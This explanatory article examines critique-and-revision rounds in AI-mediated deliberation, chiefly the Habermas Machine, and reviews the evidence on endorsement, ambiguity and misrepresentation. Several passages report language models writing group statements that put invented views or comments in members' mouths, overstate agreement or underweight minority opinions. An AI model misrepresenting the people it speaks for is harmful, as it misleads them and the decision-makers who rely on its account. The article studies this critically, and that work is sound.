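# Critique-and-revision rounds in AI-mediated group deliberation

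## What a critique-and-revision round is

In AI-mediated group deliberation, a language model, which is a program that generates text, mediates a group's discussion. The members write down what they think about a question. The model uses their answers to draft a group statement, a single text intended to express what all of them can accept, and the members judge it. Some versions add a critique-and-revision round, in which the members criticise the draft, the model writes revised versions, and the group selects one.

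Researchers at Google DeepMind built the best-studied system with such a cycle, the Habermas Machine. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the theorist who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it in experiments with 5,734 adults living in the United Kingdom.

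Public consultations have long involved drafting a text, inviting comments and drafting again, but the process is slow. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how patients, doctors and advocates in the United States remade the rules for allocating donor kidneys. It took them 20 years and many rounds of feedback to arrive at a formula with ten variables, which doctors and patient groups praised. A language model produces a draft in seconds, so a small group can go through the same process on one question in about 15 minutes.

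Participants are invited to comment because a text written on their behalf can misrepresent them. It can drop a condition that mattered to someone, or credit the group with a proposal that nobody made. One statement in the Habermas Machine's published data, on whether Britain should try to reduce its prison population, argues for community punishment and rehabilitation, then adds a paragraph of "final comments" from the participants saying that the group worked well together and that nobody in it strongly disagreed with the majority. The procedure never supplies the model with closing comments from members, so the model most likely wrote the paragraph itself. Its claims may have been true of that group, but no member had made them. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) cut stray material of this sort from 29 statements when they re-analysed the data in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in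 Prescriptive Text*.

Asking the members is the obvious check, and critics of the Habermas Machine want something similar. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, a 2026 review, finds that these critics often object that high approval is too limited a measure of good deliberation. The review adds that participants must also be able to trace, contest and reshape the way a text represents them. A critique round gives them a chance to contest it, but whether they can also trace or reshape it depends on the details of the procedure.

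### From private opinions to a final choice

Tessler and colleagues put people into small groups, usually of five, and gave each group three questions over about an hour. The questions were about British public policy, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 or privatise the National Health Service. Before the first question and again after the last, participants rated their agreement with a one-line position on each issue. These ratings, which were separate from the drafting process, show who the dissenters were (members whose position only a minority of the group held) and whose views changed.

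For each question, the members first write their opinions in private. They have five minutes to write between 10 and 200 words, and the average opinion was 65 words long. Most people gave a position and a reason for it. The machine then produces several candidate statements from the opinions. Dong and colleagues report that it produced four in the virtual citizens' assembly, a run of the experiment with 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status.

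Members rate every candidate on two seven-point scales, one for how much they personally agree with it and one for its quality. The agreement rating is called an endorsement. The two ratings can differ, since a member may think a statement is well argued and still disagree with it. Members also rank the candidates in order of agreement, and the one that does best on the combined rankings becomes the initial statement.

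The initial statement goes back to the group, and each member again writes a short paragraph in private, this time critiquing the statement. The machine generates a second set of candidates, which members rate and rank as before, and the winner becomes the revised statement. Each member then chooses between the initial and revised statements, to check whether the revision is an improvement. Members preferred the revised statement in about two thirds of these choices. Work on the question ends with a short survey on whether the process affected members' views. Participants knew throughout that an algorithm had written the statements.

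This arrangement copies caucus mediation, in which a human mediator meets each party privately and the parties do not negotiate face to face. Members of a Habermas Machine group never communicate directly and learn about each other's views only through the group statements. Each member therefore knows one of the five opinions first hand and has to trust the model's account of the other four. This privacy prevents anyone from dominating the conversation and lets members avoid voicing unpopular views in front of people who dislike them. Tessler and colleagues concede that the format also loses benefits of meeting in person, such as nonverbal cues and the chance to form relationships.

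The word "round" has two meanings in the literature. A deliberation round is the whole 15-minute session on one question, from opinions to survey. A critique round is only the part in which members comment, the model revises and the group selects. The design doesn't limit the number of critique rounds, and Tessler, Evans and colleagues describe a process that could repeat until a stopping point fixed in advance, but the published experiments never went beyond one critique round.

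Some of the experiments had no critique round. In the system's best-known result, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, but the researchers left the critique phase out of that comparison. They also left it out of the condition in which members only read and rated each other's opinions. The 56% result is therefore evidence about the machine's first drafts and doesn't show whether criticism improves them.

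### How the machine picks its candidates

The machine uses two language models. Both are fine-tuned versions of Chinchilla, an older DeepMind model. Fine-tuning is further training on examples of a particular task.

The larger of the two, the generative model, has 70 billion parameters and writes the drafts. Its training examples paired earlier participants' opinions, and in some cases their critiques, with group statements that people had rated as high quality. The examples came from 578 groups and covered 1,630 questions. The machine generates sixteen drafts for each statement it shows the members.

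A much smaller model, with 1.4 billion parameters, predicts how each member would rank those drafts. This is the personalised reward model. The name suggests a separate model for every person, but there is only one, and it becomes personal because the member's own writing is part of its input. Given a question, a member's opinion and a draft, it returns a number *r*, a score for how much that member is likely to agree with the draft. The researchers trained it on real rankings, which they broke down into pairs of the form "this person preferred A to B", using a standard formula called the Bradley-Terry model:

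P(member prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that the member prefers A is 50%. It rises to about 73% if A's score is higher by 1, and to about 88% if it is higher by 2. The prediction depends on what the member wrote, so a concern the member left out cannot affect it, and a member who writes the minimum of ten words gives the model very little information.

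The machine now has sixteen drafts and a predicted ranking of them for each member, which it uses to hold a simulated election under the Schulze method. For every pair of drafts, the method counts how many members are predicted to rank the first above the second. A draft that wins all its pairings wins the election. Sometimes no draft does, because A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. The method then compares chains of pairwise victories that link one draft to another. A chain is as strong as its narrowest victory, and the winner is a draft whose strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as that rival's strongest chain back.

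DeepMind's researchers wanted a rule under which near-copies do not split the vote, an obvious danger when one model writes all the candidates. Suppose three of a group's five members want to lower the voting age and two do not, and the model has written three almost identical drafts in favour and one against. If each of the three supporters has a different favourite, the draft against wins a count of first choices with two votes, while the others get one each, even though three of the five members rank it last. In pairwise counts, every draft in favour beats it by three to two, so one of those three wins under the Schulze method.

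Each member's ranking counts equally in this election, so a draft that four of five members prefer to every alternative will win however the fifth ranks it. A lone dissenter in such a group can therefore influence the outcome only through the wording of the drafts.

Each stage therefore has two elections. In the first, which is simulated, the machine uses predicted votes to choose among sixteen drafts that members never see. It repeats this process to obtain several statements, which would mean 64 drafts for the four statements shown to members of the citizens' assembly. In the second, members rank the statements themselves, and their rankings decide the winner. They choose freely, but from a shortlist already shaped by predictions of their choices. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the Habermas Machine infers people's preferences,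 whereas some comparable systems ask for them. Tessler, Evans and colleagues report that, in tests that removed parts of the machine, the simulated election contributed most to the endorsement its statements received.

### What goes into a revision

The generative model writes the revised candidates from the members' critiques, their original opinions, and the initial statement that won the first vote. Tessler and colleagues do not list the losing candidates, or the members' ratings and rankings of them, among its inputs. A draft that came a close second, or one that the dissenters loved and the others could accept, would therefore influence the revision only if somebody mentioned it in a critique.

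The personalised reward model also uses the critiques, together with the opinions, to predict how members would rank the new drafts. A critique can therefore change both what the generative model writes and which of the sixteen drafts wins the simulated election. Suppose a member objects to a sentence about taxation and only three of the new drafts omit it. The objection should raise that member's predicted scores for those three, but whether one of them wins also depends on the predicted rankings of the other four members.

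As the researchers describe it, the training did not directly reward the machine for answering critiques. The generative model learned from statements that people had rated highly, and the reward model learned from rankings. If a revision addresses an objection, that is because readers tend to like statements that do. This connection is plausible but indirect, and a revision could please most of a group while leaving one member's objection unaddressed. The procedure also does not show members which critique led to which change, so a member has to compare the initial and revised statements to find out how an objection was handled.

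Outside researchers can make the comparison too, because DeepMind published the opinions, critiques, statements and rankings. However, Dong and colleagues found that the field for the winning statement in the table of candidates holds only a placeholder. They treated the candidate with the best average rank as the winner, which can differ from the winner under the Schulze method. Anyone studying how the machine responded to a critique therefore needs to first work out which draft the critique was about.

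### An invented group

The following case is made up, but the citizens' assembly did discuss its question, whether the UK should raise the retirement age from 66 to 68.

Ruth is against, because nurses and builders are worn out well before 68. Tom is against as well, since people in poor districts die younger and would get little pension for their money. Priya opposes a rise now but would accept one with ten years' notice. Jess's worry is that people who lose a job at 64 rarely find another. Colin is in favour: there are fewer workers for every pensioner than there used to be, and somebody has to pay. On the bare question the group divides four to one, and Colin is the dissenter. This is the initial statement that wins their vote:

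> We do not think the retirement age should rise to 68. Many people in physical jobs cannot work that long, and people in poorer areas would have few years left to enjoy a pension. We recognise that pensions are expensive, and believe the money should come from higher taxes on the wealthy.

Ruth and Tom write that they are happy with it. Priya objects that she never ruled out a rise for good. Jess asks where the tax on the wealthy came from, as she certainly had not proposed one. Colin complains that "we" does not include him and that his whole argument has shrunk to half a sentence. After the critique round the group has this:

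> Most of us do not think the retirement age should rise to 68. Many people in physical jobs cannot work that long, and people in poorer areas would have few years left to enjoy a pension. Some of us could accept a later rise with at least ten years' notice. We also recognise the concern that a smaller workforce cannot pay the present cost of pensions.

All five members prefer the revised statement because it drops the invented tax, includes Priya's condition, and no longer attributes to Colin a view he rejects. But it still omits Jess's point about losing a job at 64, because her critique was about the tax and no one else pointed out the omission.

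A sceptic would also notice that the second sentence has not changed and the first has changed only in its opening words. The revised statement is the initial one with amendments. If the first vote had gone to a draft about how to share the cost of pensions fairly between generations, the same five people might have finished with a text that treated the retirement age as one option among several. Colin has also learned that he is outnumbered. If he is less keen on raising the retirement age in the closing survey, the two statements do not show whether Ruth's point about nurses and builders persuaded him or he simply did not like being the odd one out.

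### Two hopes and two fears

Supporters and sceptics of critique rounds can sometimes both be right. A revision could correct every error that members report and still be shaped by whichever draft happened to win first. It could also give a dissenter's argument more space while the dissenter moves towards the majority's view. These claims need to be tested separately, and each must be specific enough that a test could show it to be false.

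One hope is that critiques expose misrepresentation, meaning any mismatch between members' views and the views that the statement explicitly or implicitly attributes to them. If they do, revisions that take account of the critiques will remove errors about members' views more often than revisions written without the critiques.

Another possibility is that critiques protect dissenters, who have the most to object to in a draft that suits everyone else. If so, the revised statement will give the minority's position more weight than the initial statement did, and dissenters will endorse it more strongly. Tessler and colleagues report that revised statements do give the minority's position more weight.

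The first draft may act as an anchor. Human mediators run a similar risk when they have all the parties work on a single text. If the draft does act as an anchor, two groups with identical opinions that start from different drafts will produce final statements that differ in the same direction as those drafts.

The last fear is that a critique round adds to majority pressure, which is any influence that moves dissenters towards the majority because it is the majority and not because of its reasons. If it does, dissenters who go through a round will move further towards the majority's position than dissenters who read the same arguments without learning how many people hold them.

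## Whether critiques make a statement more widely endorsed

Most published evidence on critique rounds concerns endorsement, measured by members' agreement ratings. Tessler and colleagues designed the Habermas Machine to maximise endorsement, and they tested the critique round by asking whether members preferred the revised statement to the initial one. People rarely agree with a text that misdescribes them or leaves out their main concern, so a rise in endorsement may mean that critiques fixed one of these problems. But endorsement can also rise for unrelated reasons.

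### What an endorsement measures

Endorsement ratings record whether members personally agree with a statement. Neither they nor the separate quality ratings measure accuracy or fairness. A group statement is accurate if it matches what the members wrote, and fair if it treats their views even-handedly. Judging either requires reading all five opinions, but each member reads only their own, so they can only tell when the statement misrepresents their own view.

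A statement can therefore win everyone's agreement while representing nobody well. The invented group that discussed the retirement age might have received this:

> Everyone who has worked hard deserves a secure and dignified retirement. The pension system must be fair to all generations and affordable for the country. Before changing the retirement age, the government should think carefully about the effects on people in different kinds of work.

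All five members could agree with it. Ruth would take "different kinds of work" to mean nurses and builders, and Colin would be glad to see the cost mentioned. It doesn't attribute to any of them a view they reject. But a minister who read it would not learn that four of the five oppose a rise to 68, that Priya would accept one with ten years' notice, or that Colin is in favour. A statement that plainly reported the division would be more informative, but Colin would probably give it a lower rating.

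The members' rankings offer some protection against bland statements. Ruth, Tom, Priya and Jess might all agree with the bland statement but still rank it below a draft that clearly opposes the rise, and it would then lose by four votes to one. It can win if no specific draft has majority support, for instance because the people who want a change disagree about which one.

Endorsement does carry some information about how well a statement represents the members' opinions. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) tested a predecessor of the Habermas Machine by having it write consensus statements from the opinions of only some members of a group, without telling the group. The excluded members were more likely to dissent. But leaving out a person's entire opinion is a large error, and a smaller one, such as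 omitting a condition from that opinion, might not affect the ratings.

Higher endorsement can also come without a detectable gain in fairness. Participants endorsed the machine's statements more strongly than those by human mediators, and Tessler and colleagues asked 155 outside raters to judge both kinds on nine dimensions. The raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's perspective. The researchers found no statistical difference in ratings of whether a statement summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The one-page summary printed with the article nevertheless lists perceived fairness among the dimensions on which the machine did better. It may refer instead to the finding that raters thought the machine's statements less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion.

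Members may endorse a statement they partly disagree with because they think it came out of a fair process. Tessler and colleagues mention this possibility and call it a form of "settled disagreement". It complicates any test of critique rounds, because an invitation to comment makes a process look fairer and so could raise endorsement even if the model ignored every comment.

Some critics doubt that endorsement is worth maximising. A critique of the Habermas Machine in Communications of the ACM argues that disagreements and emotional responses help participants understand one another's values, and may do more for mutual respect than support for a machine's statement does. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports a related argument by Volpe, that Habermas did not think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus. For these critics, a critique round that raised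 endorsement by playing down a conflict would have done harm.

### How often members prefer the revision

Tessler and colleagues report members' final choices between the initial and revised statements for three main cohorts, with a total of 1,692 participants in 349 groups. Participants preferred the revised statement 68% of the time in the first cohort, 64% in the second and 66% in the third. The 95% confidence intervals all lie between 62% and 71%, well above the 50% expected if people had no preference. The cohorts also discussed topics that the researchers had kept out of the machine's training data. Members of the citizens' assembly preferred the revised statements too.

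In a typical group of five, then, three or four members prefer the revision and one or two prefer the initial statement. The percentages do not show whether those one or two are dissenters whom the revision did not satisfy or members of the majority who liked the initial statement as it was. They also do not show how strongly members preferred the revision. A member who found it slightly better worded counts the same as one who could not accept the initial statement at all.

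The more serious difficulty is that participants might have preferred the revision whatever the model had done with their critiques. They always saw it later, after doing more work, and people tend to value a result more when they have worked for it, a bias known as effort justification. In the classic demonstration, from 1959, Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills found that people who went through a harsher initiation to join a group liked the group more. The extra work in the Habermas Machine experiments took only a few minutes, but a small bias could still account for part of the 66% preference. Participants may also have expected a revision to be better and judged it accordingly.

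Length could also explain the preference for revised statements. When Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators, they found that a statement's length affected its ranking, endorsement and quality rating, so a revision might win only because it was longer. However, the preference remained statistically significant when the researchers used a model to estimate what it would have been between statements of equal length.

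This control may be too strict. Revisions often get longer because they add something a member asked for, such as Priya's ten years' notice in the invented group. Part of the estimated advantage of length may therefore be a real benefit of the critiques.

### Revisions written without the critiques

To separate the effect of the critiques from the effects of timing and effort, Tessler and colleagues ran a further experiment with 245 new participants in 50 groups. The procedure was the same through the critique stage. Participants then rated and ranked new statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had been given their critiques.

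All the new statements came at the same point in the session and after the same amount of work, so effort justification should have raised participants' opinion of both kinds equally and cannot explain a preference for one over the other. The researchers also registered their sample size and main analysis in advance, which left less room to pick a favourable result afterwards.

Participants ranked the statements that took account of their critiques more favourably. Controlling for length, the coefficient was 0.34 (standard error 0.12). In its comparison with human mediators, the article converts a coefficient of 0.31 into an odds ratio of 1.36, which is the standard conversion from log-odds. If 0.34 is also on the log-odds scale, the odds ratio is about 1.4, and participants would choose the critique-informed statement about 58% of the time (95% range roughly 53% to 64%) in a pairing that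 would otherwise be evenly split.

That is a smaller advantage than the 64% to 68% in the main cohorts. Timing and effort may have inflated the earlier figures. The gap could also come from the measures themselves, since one is a direct choice between two winners and the other is an estimate from rankings, adjusted for length. The experiment establishes that critiques have some effect on what members prefer, but its size is uncertain.

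How to interpret the comparison also depends on whether the version without critiques received the winning initial statement, as the machine does in an ordinary revision. The article's main text says only that this version "did not observe the critiques" and refers to the supplement for details. A figure caption calls its output an initial statement with critiques omitted, which suggests it wrote from the opinions alone, as the machine does at the first stage.

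If so, the version with critiques had a second advantage, because it could build on a text the group had already voted for. The coefficient would then measure the benefit of the whole revision stage, including the winning draft. If the version without critiques could also draw on the winning draft, the coefficient measures the effect of the critiques alone. Either way, later timing and extra effort cannot fully explain the result. Tessler, Evans and colleagues make this narrower claim in their 2026 paper, writing that the revised statements received more approval even after controlling for the time and effort participants had spent.

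Even under the more favourable reading, the comparison doesn't show whether the gain came from better drafts or from better selection among them, since critiques affect both. The participants had also just written critiques, and half of the statements they compared were produced without using them. Some may have ranked those statements lower out of annoyance, or ranked the others higher because they recognised their own words. Participants can reasonably prefer a text because it reflects their critiques, without finding that it represents the group better. Researchers could separate these two reasons by showing both kinds of statement to people who hold similar opinions but have written no critiques.

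The comparison with human mediators left out the critique phase, so it doesn't show that critique rounds help, though it is easy to misread that way. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes how the machine refines its statements through critiques and in the next sentence reports that people preferred them to human ones, as if the refinement had produced the preference. Human mediators might have gained as much as the machine, or more, from reading objections and writing a second draft, so a fair test would let both revise.

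### Whether revisions win by becoming vague

A sceptic could accept that members prefer revisions written with their critiques, but suspect that they do so because the revisions say less. The easiest way to deal with an objection is to delete the words that provoked it or replace them with weaker ones. For example, changing "The retirement age should not rise to 68" to "any rise in the retirement age needs careful thought" would remove everything Colin objected to. If the model handled every critique this way, the group's own critiques would lead to the bland statement about dignified retirement.

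Dong and colleagues devised DELTA (Divergence Evaluation of Linguistic Text Ambiguity), which measures something close to this. They define the ambiguity of a text as disagreement about what it implies in concrete cases. DELTA uses a set of texts, a set of cases to which the texts might apply, and a set of raters. For the Habermas Machine data, the texts were winning group statements and the cases were policy proposals. One case on the prison question was a law that would discourage judges from imposing sentences of under 12 months for minor, non-violent offences.

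Each rater answers two yes-or-no questions about each pair of statement and case. One asks whether the proposal supports or is compatible with the statement, and the other asks whether it contradicts it. Let *q* be 1 if the rater answers yes to the first and 0 if not, and let *q′* be the same for the second. The rater's judgement is

x = (q + (1 − q′)) / 2

This gives 1 for a proposal that the rater thinks fits the statement, 0 for one that conflicts with it, and ½ when the two answers do not settle the matter, for instance because the rater thinks the statement neither supports nor contradicts the proposal. The next step averages the judgements of all the raters to get x̄, and the disagreement on that case is

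d = 4 · x̄ · (1 − x̄)

The score *d* is 0 when all the raters think the proposal fits the statement or all think it conflicts, and reaches its maximum of 1 when they split evenly. If 27 of 30 raters think a proposal fits and three think it conflicts, x̄ is 0.9 and *d* is 0.36. A statement's DELTA score is its average *d* over all the cases, so a statement with two cases, one at 0.36 and the other at 1, would score 0.68.

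The score rises when raters are sure of their answers but contradict one another, and also when individual raters cannot tell what the statement implies. If every rater gives ½, *d* is again 1, even though no one disagrees. Both are reasonable signs of an ambiguous text.

Dong and colleagues expected ambiguity to help people agree, because it lets them put off their disputes until somebody has to apply the text. They first looked at four public consultations, one on regulating Uber in Taiwan and three on climate policy in Austria. All four used Pol.is, a platform where people submit short statements and vote on one another's. The platform sorts voters into two opinion groups, and the researchers scored each statement by its agreement rate in the group that agreed with it less. More ambiguous statements did not reliably score higher in any of the four consultations.

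They then analyzed the 203 discussions from the Habermas Machine's citizens' assembly that had begun with at least one member on each side of the question. For each question, they ranked the winning statements from least to most ambiguous and compared members' ratings of them. The share of "strongly agree" ratings fell significantly as ambiguity rose. The combined share of "slightly agree" and neutral ratings rose by a similar amount, while ratings on the disagree side changed only modestly. Ambiguity therefore seems to have reduced strong support without winning over many opponents.

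This counts against the suspicion that softer wording made revised statements popular, because more ambiguous statements should then have met with less disagreement. But the evidence is a correlation across groups, and a group that is hard to reconcile may produce both an ambiguous statement and lukewarm ratings. Dong and colleagues also did not adjust for statement length.

The scores are less reliable than the formula suggests, because the raters were simulated. One language model, GPT-5, generated the cases and 30 imaginary people, and another, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered for them. The instructions did not mention that the discussions had taken place in Britain, so one of the raters for the statements on prisons was a 67-year-old homeowner in Michigan worried about her property tax. Dong and colleagues checked the method against human raters in only one domain, 20 policies on free speech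 at American universities. The rank correlation between simulated and human scores was 0.48, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. They call this moderate, and they did not run the same check on the Habermas Machine statements.

DELTA may also fail to detect the blandest texts. Almost any pension reform is compatible with the statement that retirement should be dignified and the system fair and affordable. If every rater judged every reform compatible with the statement and none contradictory to it, *x* would be 1 in every case and the statement would score 0, the same as a perfectly precise one. If the raters instead thought the statement had no bearing on the reforms, they would answer no to both questions and it would score 1. A low score can therefore mean that a text is clear or that it rules nothing out, so the finding about ambiguity provides little evidence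 about platitudes that everyone reads the same way.

Above all, the analysis cannot show whether statements become vaguer after a critique round, because it relates ambiguity to ratings across 612 winners pooled from both stages and does not compare initial statements with revised ones. The researchers already have the scores for a direct test, since they scored all the statements on a question in a single run. By their counts, 305 discussions have a scored winner from each stage. Subtracting the initial winner's ambiguity score from the revised winner's in each discussion would show whether revision tends to make statements more ambiguous, and whether members prefer the revisions that do.

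## What counts as misrepresentation and who can detect it

A clear statement can still misrepresent the group's views. Members can easily find some of these errors but cannot detect others, because each member has read only one of the opinions the statement is based on.

### Kinds of misrepresentation

The invented group that discussed raising the retirement age to 68 can illustrate six kinds of error. Four of its members opposed the rise and Colin supported it.

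The simplest error is omission, where a statement leaves out something that matters to a member, such as Jess's point that people who lose a job at 64 rarely find another. Every short text leaves things out, and few people would mind if a statement mentioned nurses but not builders. But leaving out Jess's point misrepresents her if readers would conclude that nobody in the group had this worry.

A statement distorts a member's view when it includes the view but changes it. Priya would accept a later rise with ten years' notice, so a statement that she opposes any rise distorts her position. A statement can also attribute to the group a view that nobody holds, as the first draft did when it proposed higher taxes on the wealthy.

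A statement can misrepresent how many people hold each view even if every sentence in it is true. For example, "Some of us oppose a rise and others support it" is true of this group, but a reader would assume an even split.

A statement can also reach a member's conclusion for reasons the member rejects. Suppose it said the pension age should stay at 66 because the country can easily afford its pensions. Ruth agrees about the age, but only because nurses and builders are worn out before 68, and she may well think pensions cost too much. The difference would matter if the government offered to exempt physical jobs from the increase, which would answer Ruth's objection but not the one in the statement.

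The last kind is overstated agreement. "We all oppose a rise" is false because Colin doesn't oppose one, and "We oppose a rise" also suggests that everyone does. This error can also arise after the group has finished. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* mentions the risk that someone will present a consensus statement as a unanimous view.

The same paper includes a statement that contains several of these errors. The researchers picked it at random from those their model had written, each based on three participants' opinions on a divisive question. This one was about whether to lower the speed limit on roads. One participant thought the higher limits were fine but wanted some of the lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas, reduced and better enforced. Another said yes, because fast driving pollutes, wastes fuel and kills people. The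 third thought the limits were mainly fine and liked the reduced ones near schools. The model wrote, "We believe that speed limits are currently appropriate." It also called for stricter enforcement near schools and more education about the effects of driving too fast.

The opening sentence contradicts the second participant and distorts the first. Only one of the three had mentioned enforcement, and none had proposed educating drivers. The text leaves out road deaths and presents pollution and fuel as facts that drivers ought to learn rather than as reasons to lower the limit.

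The statement on speed limits says that "we also feel" a need for education, which presents the model's idea as the group's. Proposing the idea could be defended. Tessler, Evans and colleagues define common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they hold it as a deep personal belief, and they suggest that a mediator might sometimes propose a plan that no participant has raised, to move the discussion on. That seems reasonable, but the model could have made the same proposal without misrepresenting anyone by writing "the group might consider".

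There is also a limit to what anyone can check. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) argues that a collective will does not exist independently of the procedure that produces it, so there can be several reasonable representations of it and no original to compare them with. Claims about individual members can still be checked. For example, a claim that Priya opposes any rise can be compared with what she wrote. But no such comparison can settle whether the group's statement should open with the physical strain of work or the cost of pensions, and a member who dislikes the order is disagreeing with an editorial choice.

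Revel and Pénigaud also propose a "mirror criterion", under which individuals "must be and feel seen" if they are to consent to power. One condition can be met without the other. Tessler, Evans and colleagues report that participants in the Habermas Machine experiments felt most of the time that they had affected the final outcome. This is good evidence that they felt seen, but they could compare the outcome only with their own opinions.

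### Evidence that drafts misrepresent people

The Habermas Machine's predecessor, which wrote first drafts without critiques, provides a rough measure of overstated agreement. About half of its discussions started with members on both sides of the question. In 40.8% of these, the main model produced at least one statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with. In the rest, every statement lacked at least one member's support, so any that used "we" without qualification overstated the group's agreement.

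The largest study of the problem, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), examined how language models summarize many opinions. The researchers collected 1,000 opinions from Americans on whether the Trump administration's tariffs would have a positive or negative impact, and 1,000 on how AI had changed their lives. They counted participants as the minority if they said their opinion differed from that of most people in the country. Every model tested represented the minority's opinions less well than the others. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap reached 0.08 for tariffs and was about 0.02 for AI. The researchers attribute the larger gap to the scarcity of minority opinions on tariffs, which made them easier to overlook.

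The participants did not score these summaries themselves. A small model called DeliberationJudge did, after training on ratings from 3,600 other people, each of whom had written an opinion and then rated how far a summary reflected it. It converts a rating into a score with the formula

score = (rating + 1) / 8

so a gap of 0.08 equals 0.64 of a point on the five-point scale that people used. That is large enough to matter, if the judge is right. But its scores for representativeness had a correlation of only 0.50 with human ratings, and a judge that was worse at recognising unusual opinions would produce the same gap even if the summaries were fair. The definition of a minority is also uncertain, since people can be mistaken about what most of the country thinks.

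Zhu and colleagues also list sensitivity to the order of the opinions as a weakness of these models. This claim is less well supported, because the analyses in the main text vary the number of opinions, the topic, the type of question and the size of the model, but not the order. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) offers better evidence, from summaries of parliamentary debates. With the default method, all the models tested showed a strong bias linked to speaking order, and all except GPT-5 significantly favoured people who spoke early or late over those in the middle. A prompt intended to correct the bias had no significant effect.

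These biases may be weaker in a Habermas Machine group, because five opinions of 65 words each are much easier to keep track of than a parliamentary debate or 1,000 comments. Zhu and colleagues also used models with no special training and gave them only a short instruction to write an overall summary. Tessler, Evans and colleagues report that the Habermas Machine's initial statements gave minority opinions roughly proportional weight. But even if statements are fair on average across many groups, individual statements can still misrepresent individual people, and a critique round is supposed to catch those errors.

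### From an error to its correction

The argument that critiques expose misrepresentation holds only if a member whom the draft misrepresents notices the error and mentions it in a critique, the model understands the complaint, and the member then sees a text without the error.

An experiment by Bakker and colleagues provides some evidence on whether people notice misrepresentation. The researchers secretly withheld one or two of a group's five opinions from the model. Members whose opinions it never received agreed with the statements less, by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale (confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73), but rated the statements' quality about the same as other members did. The experiment tested whether the model was using the group's opinions or just writing statements that anyone would like, and the difference in agreement is good evidence that it was using them.

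The lower ratings from excluded members are weaker evidence that those members noticed anything was missing. We would expect people to like a text less when their views had not shaped it, whether or not they realised this. The effect is also an average. Some excluded members must have held much the same view as someone whose opinion the model received, so the statement could represent them by accident. An excluded dissenter may therefore have reacted more strongly than the average suggests.

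In later work, Zhu and colleagues came closer to the question by asking raters how far a summary reflected their perspective and, separately, whether they would approve of policymakers using it. However, the summaries were not based on the raters' own opinions. Their answers therefore show whether people recognise their views in a summary of what others wrote, but not whether they would notice an error about themselves.

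In caucus mediation, members communicate only with the mediator, which limits what they can notice however carefully they read. The table shows who could identify each kind of error by comparing the statement with their own opinion.

| Error | Who could detect it |
|---|---|
| Omission | The member whose point is missing |
| Distortion | The member whose view the statement changes |
| A view that nobody holds | Nobody for certain, since each member can disown it but may assume that another member holds it |
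| Wrong proportions | Nobody |
| Reasons a member rejects | That member, who may let them pass because the conclusion is right |
| Overstated agreement | Any member who disagrees, but not those who agree |

Jess could ask where the tax on the wealthy came from, but for all she knew, it was Tom's idea. It would be clear that nobody had proposed the tax only if all five members said they hadn't, and only the model receives all five critiques. Only the model receives every opinion, too, so the members can't check for themselves whether its statements are balanced.

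A member who has noticed an error still has to write about it. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) includes a sample system card (a document that sets out what a system does and needs) for the Habermas Machine, which describes the quality of participants' opinions and critiques as crucial. Good critiques take effort, and *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI mediation speeds up the mediator's work but not that of the participants, who must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. People also differ in how easily they can explain what is wrong with a text. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, observe that citizens often struggle to state their positions precisely, and suggest that this may do most harm to people with less education or time.

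The personalised reward model, which predicts how each member would rank the drafts, can also misread the person who wrote a critique. Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that it may be less accurate for people who struggle to express their views or who normally write in non-standard English or another language. Its training data also included too few people over 65. The machine performed equally well with a representative sample of the UK population, but the researchers still call for tests on particular subgroups. Replacing the reward model with a more modern chatbot would not necessarily help. In the researchers' experiments, the small reward model trained on people's rankings outperformed a much larger general-purpose model.

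The final step is the easiest to confirm because members of a Habermas Machine group see the revised candidates, and a member who complained about a sentence can check whether it is still there. If every candidate still contains the sentence, the member can only rank them and then choose between the initial and revised winners, both of which contain it.

The procedure can miss many errors even if each of its four steps is fairly reliable. If each step succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, the procedure would correct about 66% of errors. At 80% each, it would correct about 41%. These percentages are only illustrative, and the steps are unlikely to be independent. Someone who finds it hard to write a clear opinion is easier to misrepresent and will also find it harder to write a clear critique, which the model may then misread. The uncorrected errors would therefore tend to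 affect people who have trouble writing clearly.

### A false claim that nobody challenges

Another invented group is discussing whether to lower the voting age to 16. Amina is in favour because people of that age can work and pay tax. Ben is too, as they will live longest with the consequences of today's decisions. Carys thinks that people who vote early get into the habit. Dev would support the change if schools taught politics properly first. Ewan is against it: the law treats people as adults at 18, and voting should go with everything else. He does not mention schools. The group receives this initial statement:

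> We would all support votes at 16 if schools taught every pupil how politics works. Sixteen-year-olds can work and pay tax, and they will live longest with the decisions governments make today.

The first sentence is true of four members. Amina, Ben and Carys would support the change with or without better teaching, and Dev would support it only if the teaching improved. The sentence is false of Ewan, because better teaching would not resolve his objection.

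Amina writes that she is happy with the statement. Ben asks for a mention of climate change and Carys for her point about habit. Dev is pleased that schools come first. Ewan has been answering questions for most of an hour and leaves the box empty, which this group's software allows. The revised statement reads:

> We would all support votes at 16 if schools taught every pupil how politics works. Sixteen-year-olds can work and pay tax, and they will live longest with the effects of climate change. People who start voting young also tend to keep voting.

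The round has gone well by the usual measures. Four of the five members prefer the revised statement, and the model has acted on both requests for changes. But Ewan rates his agreement with the statement at two out of seven. An organiser who saw that rating would probably assume, correctly, that he opposes votes at 16, and not realise that the statement also makes a false claim about him.

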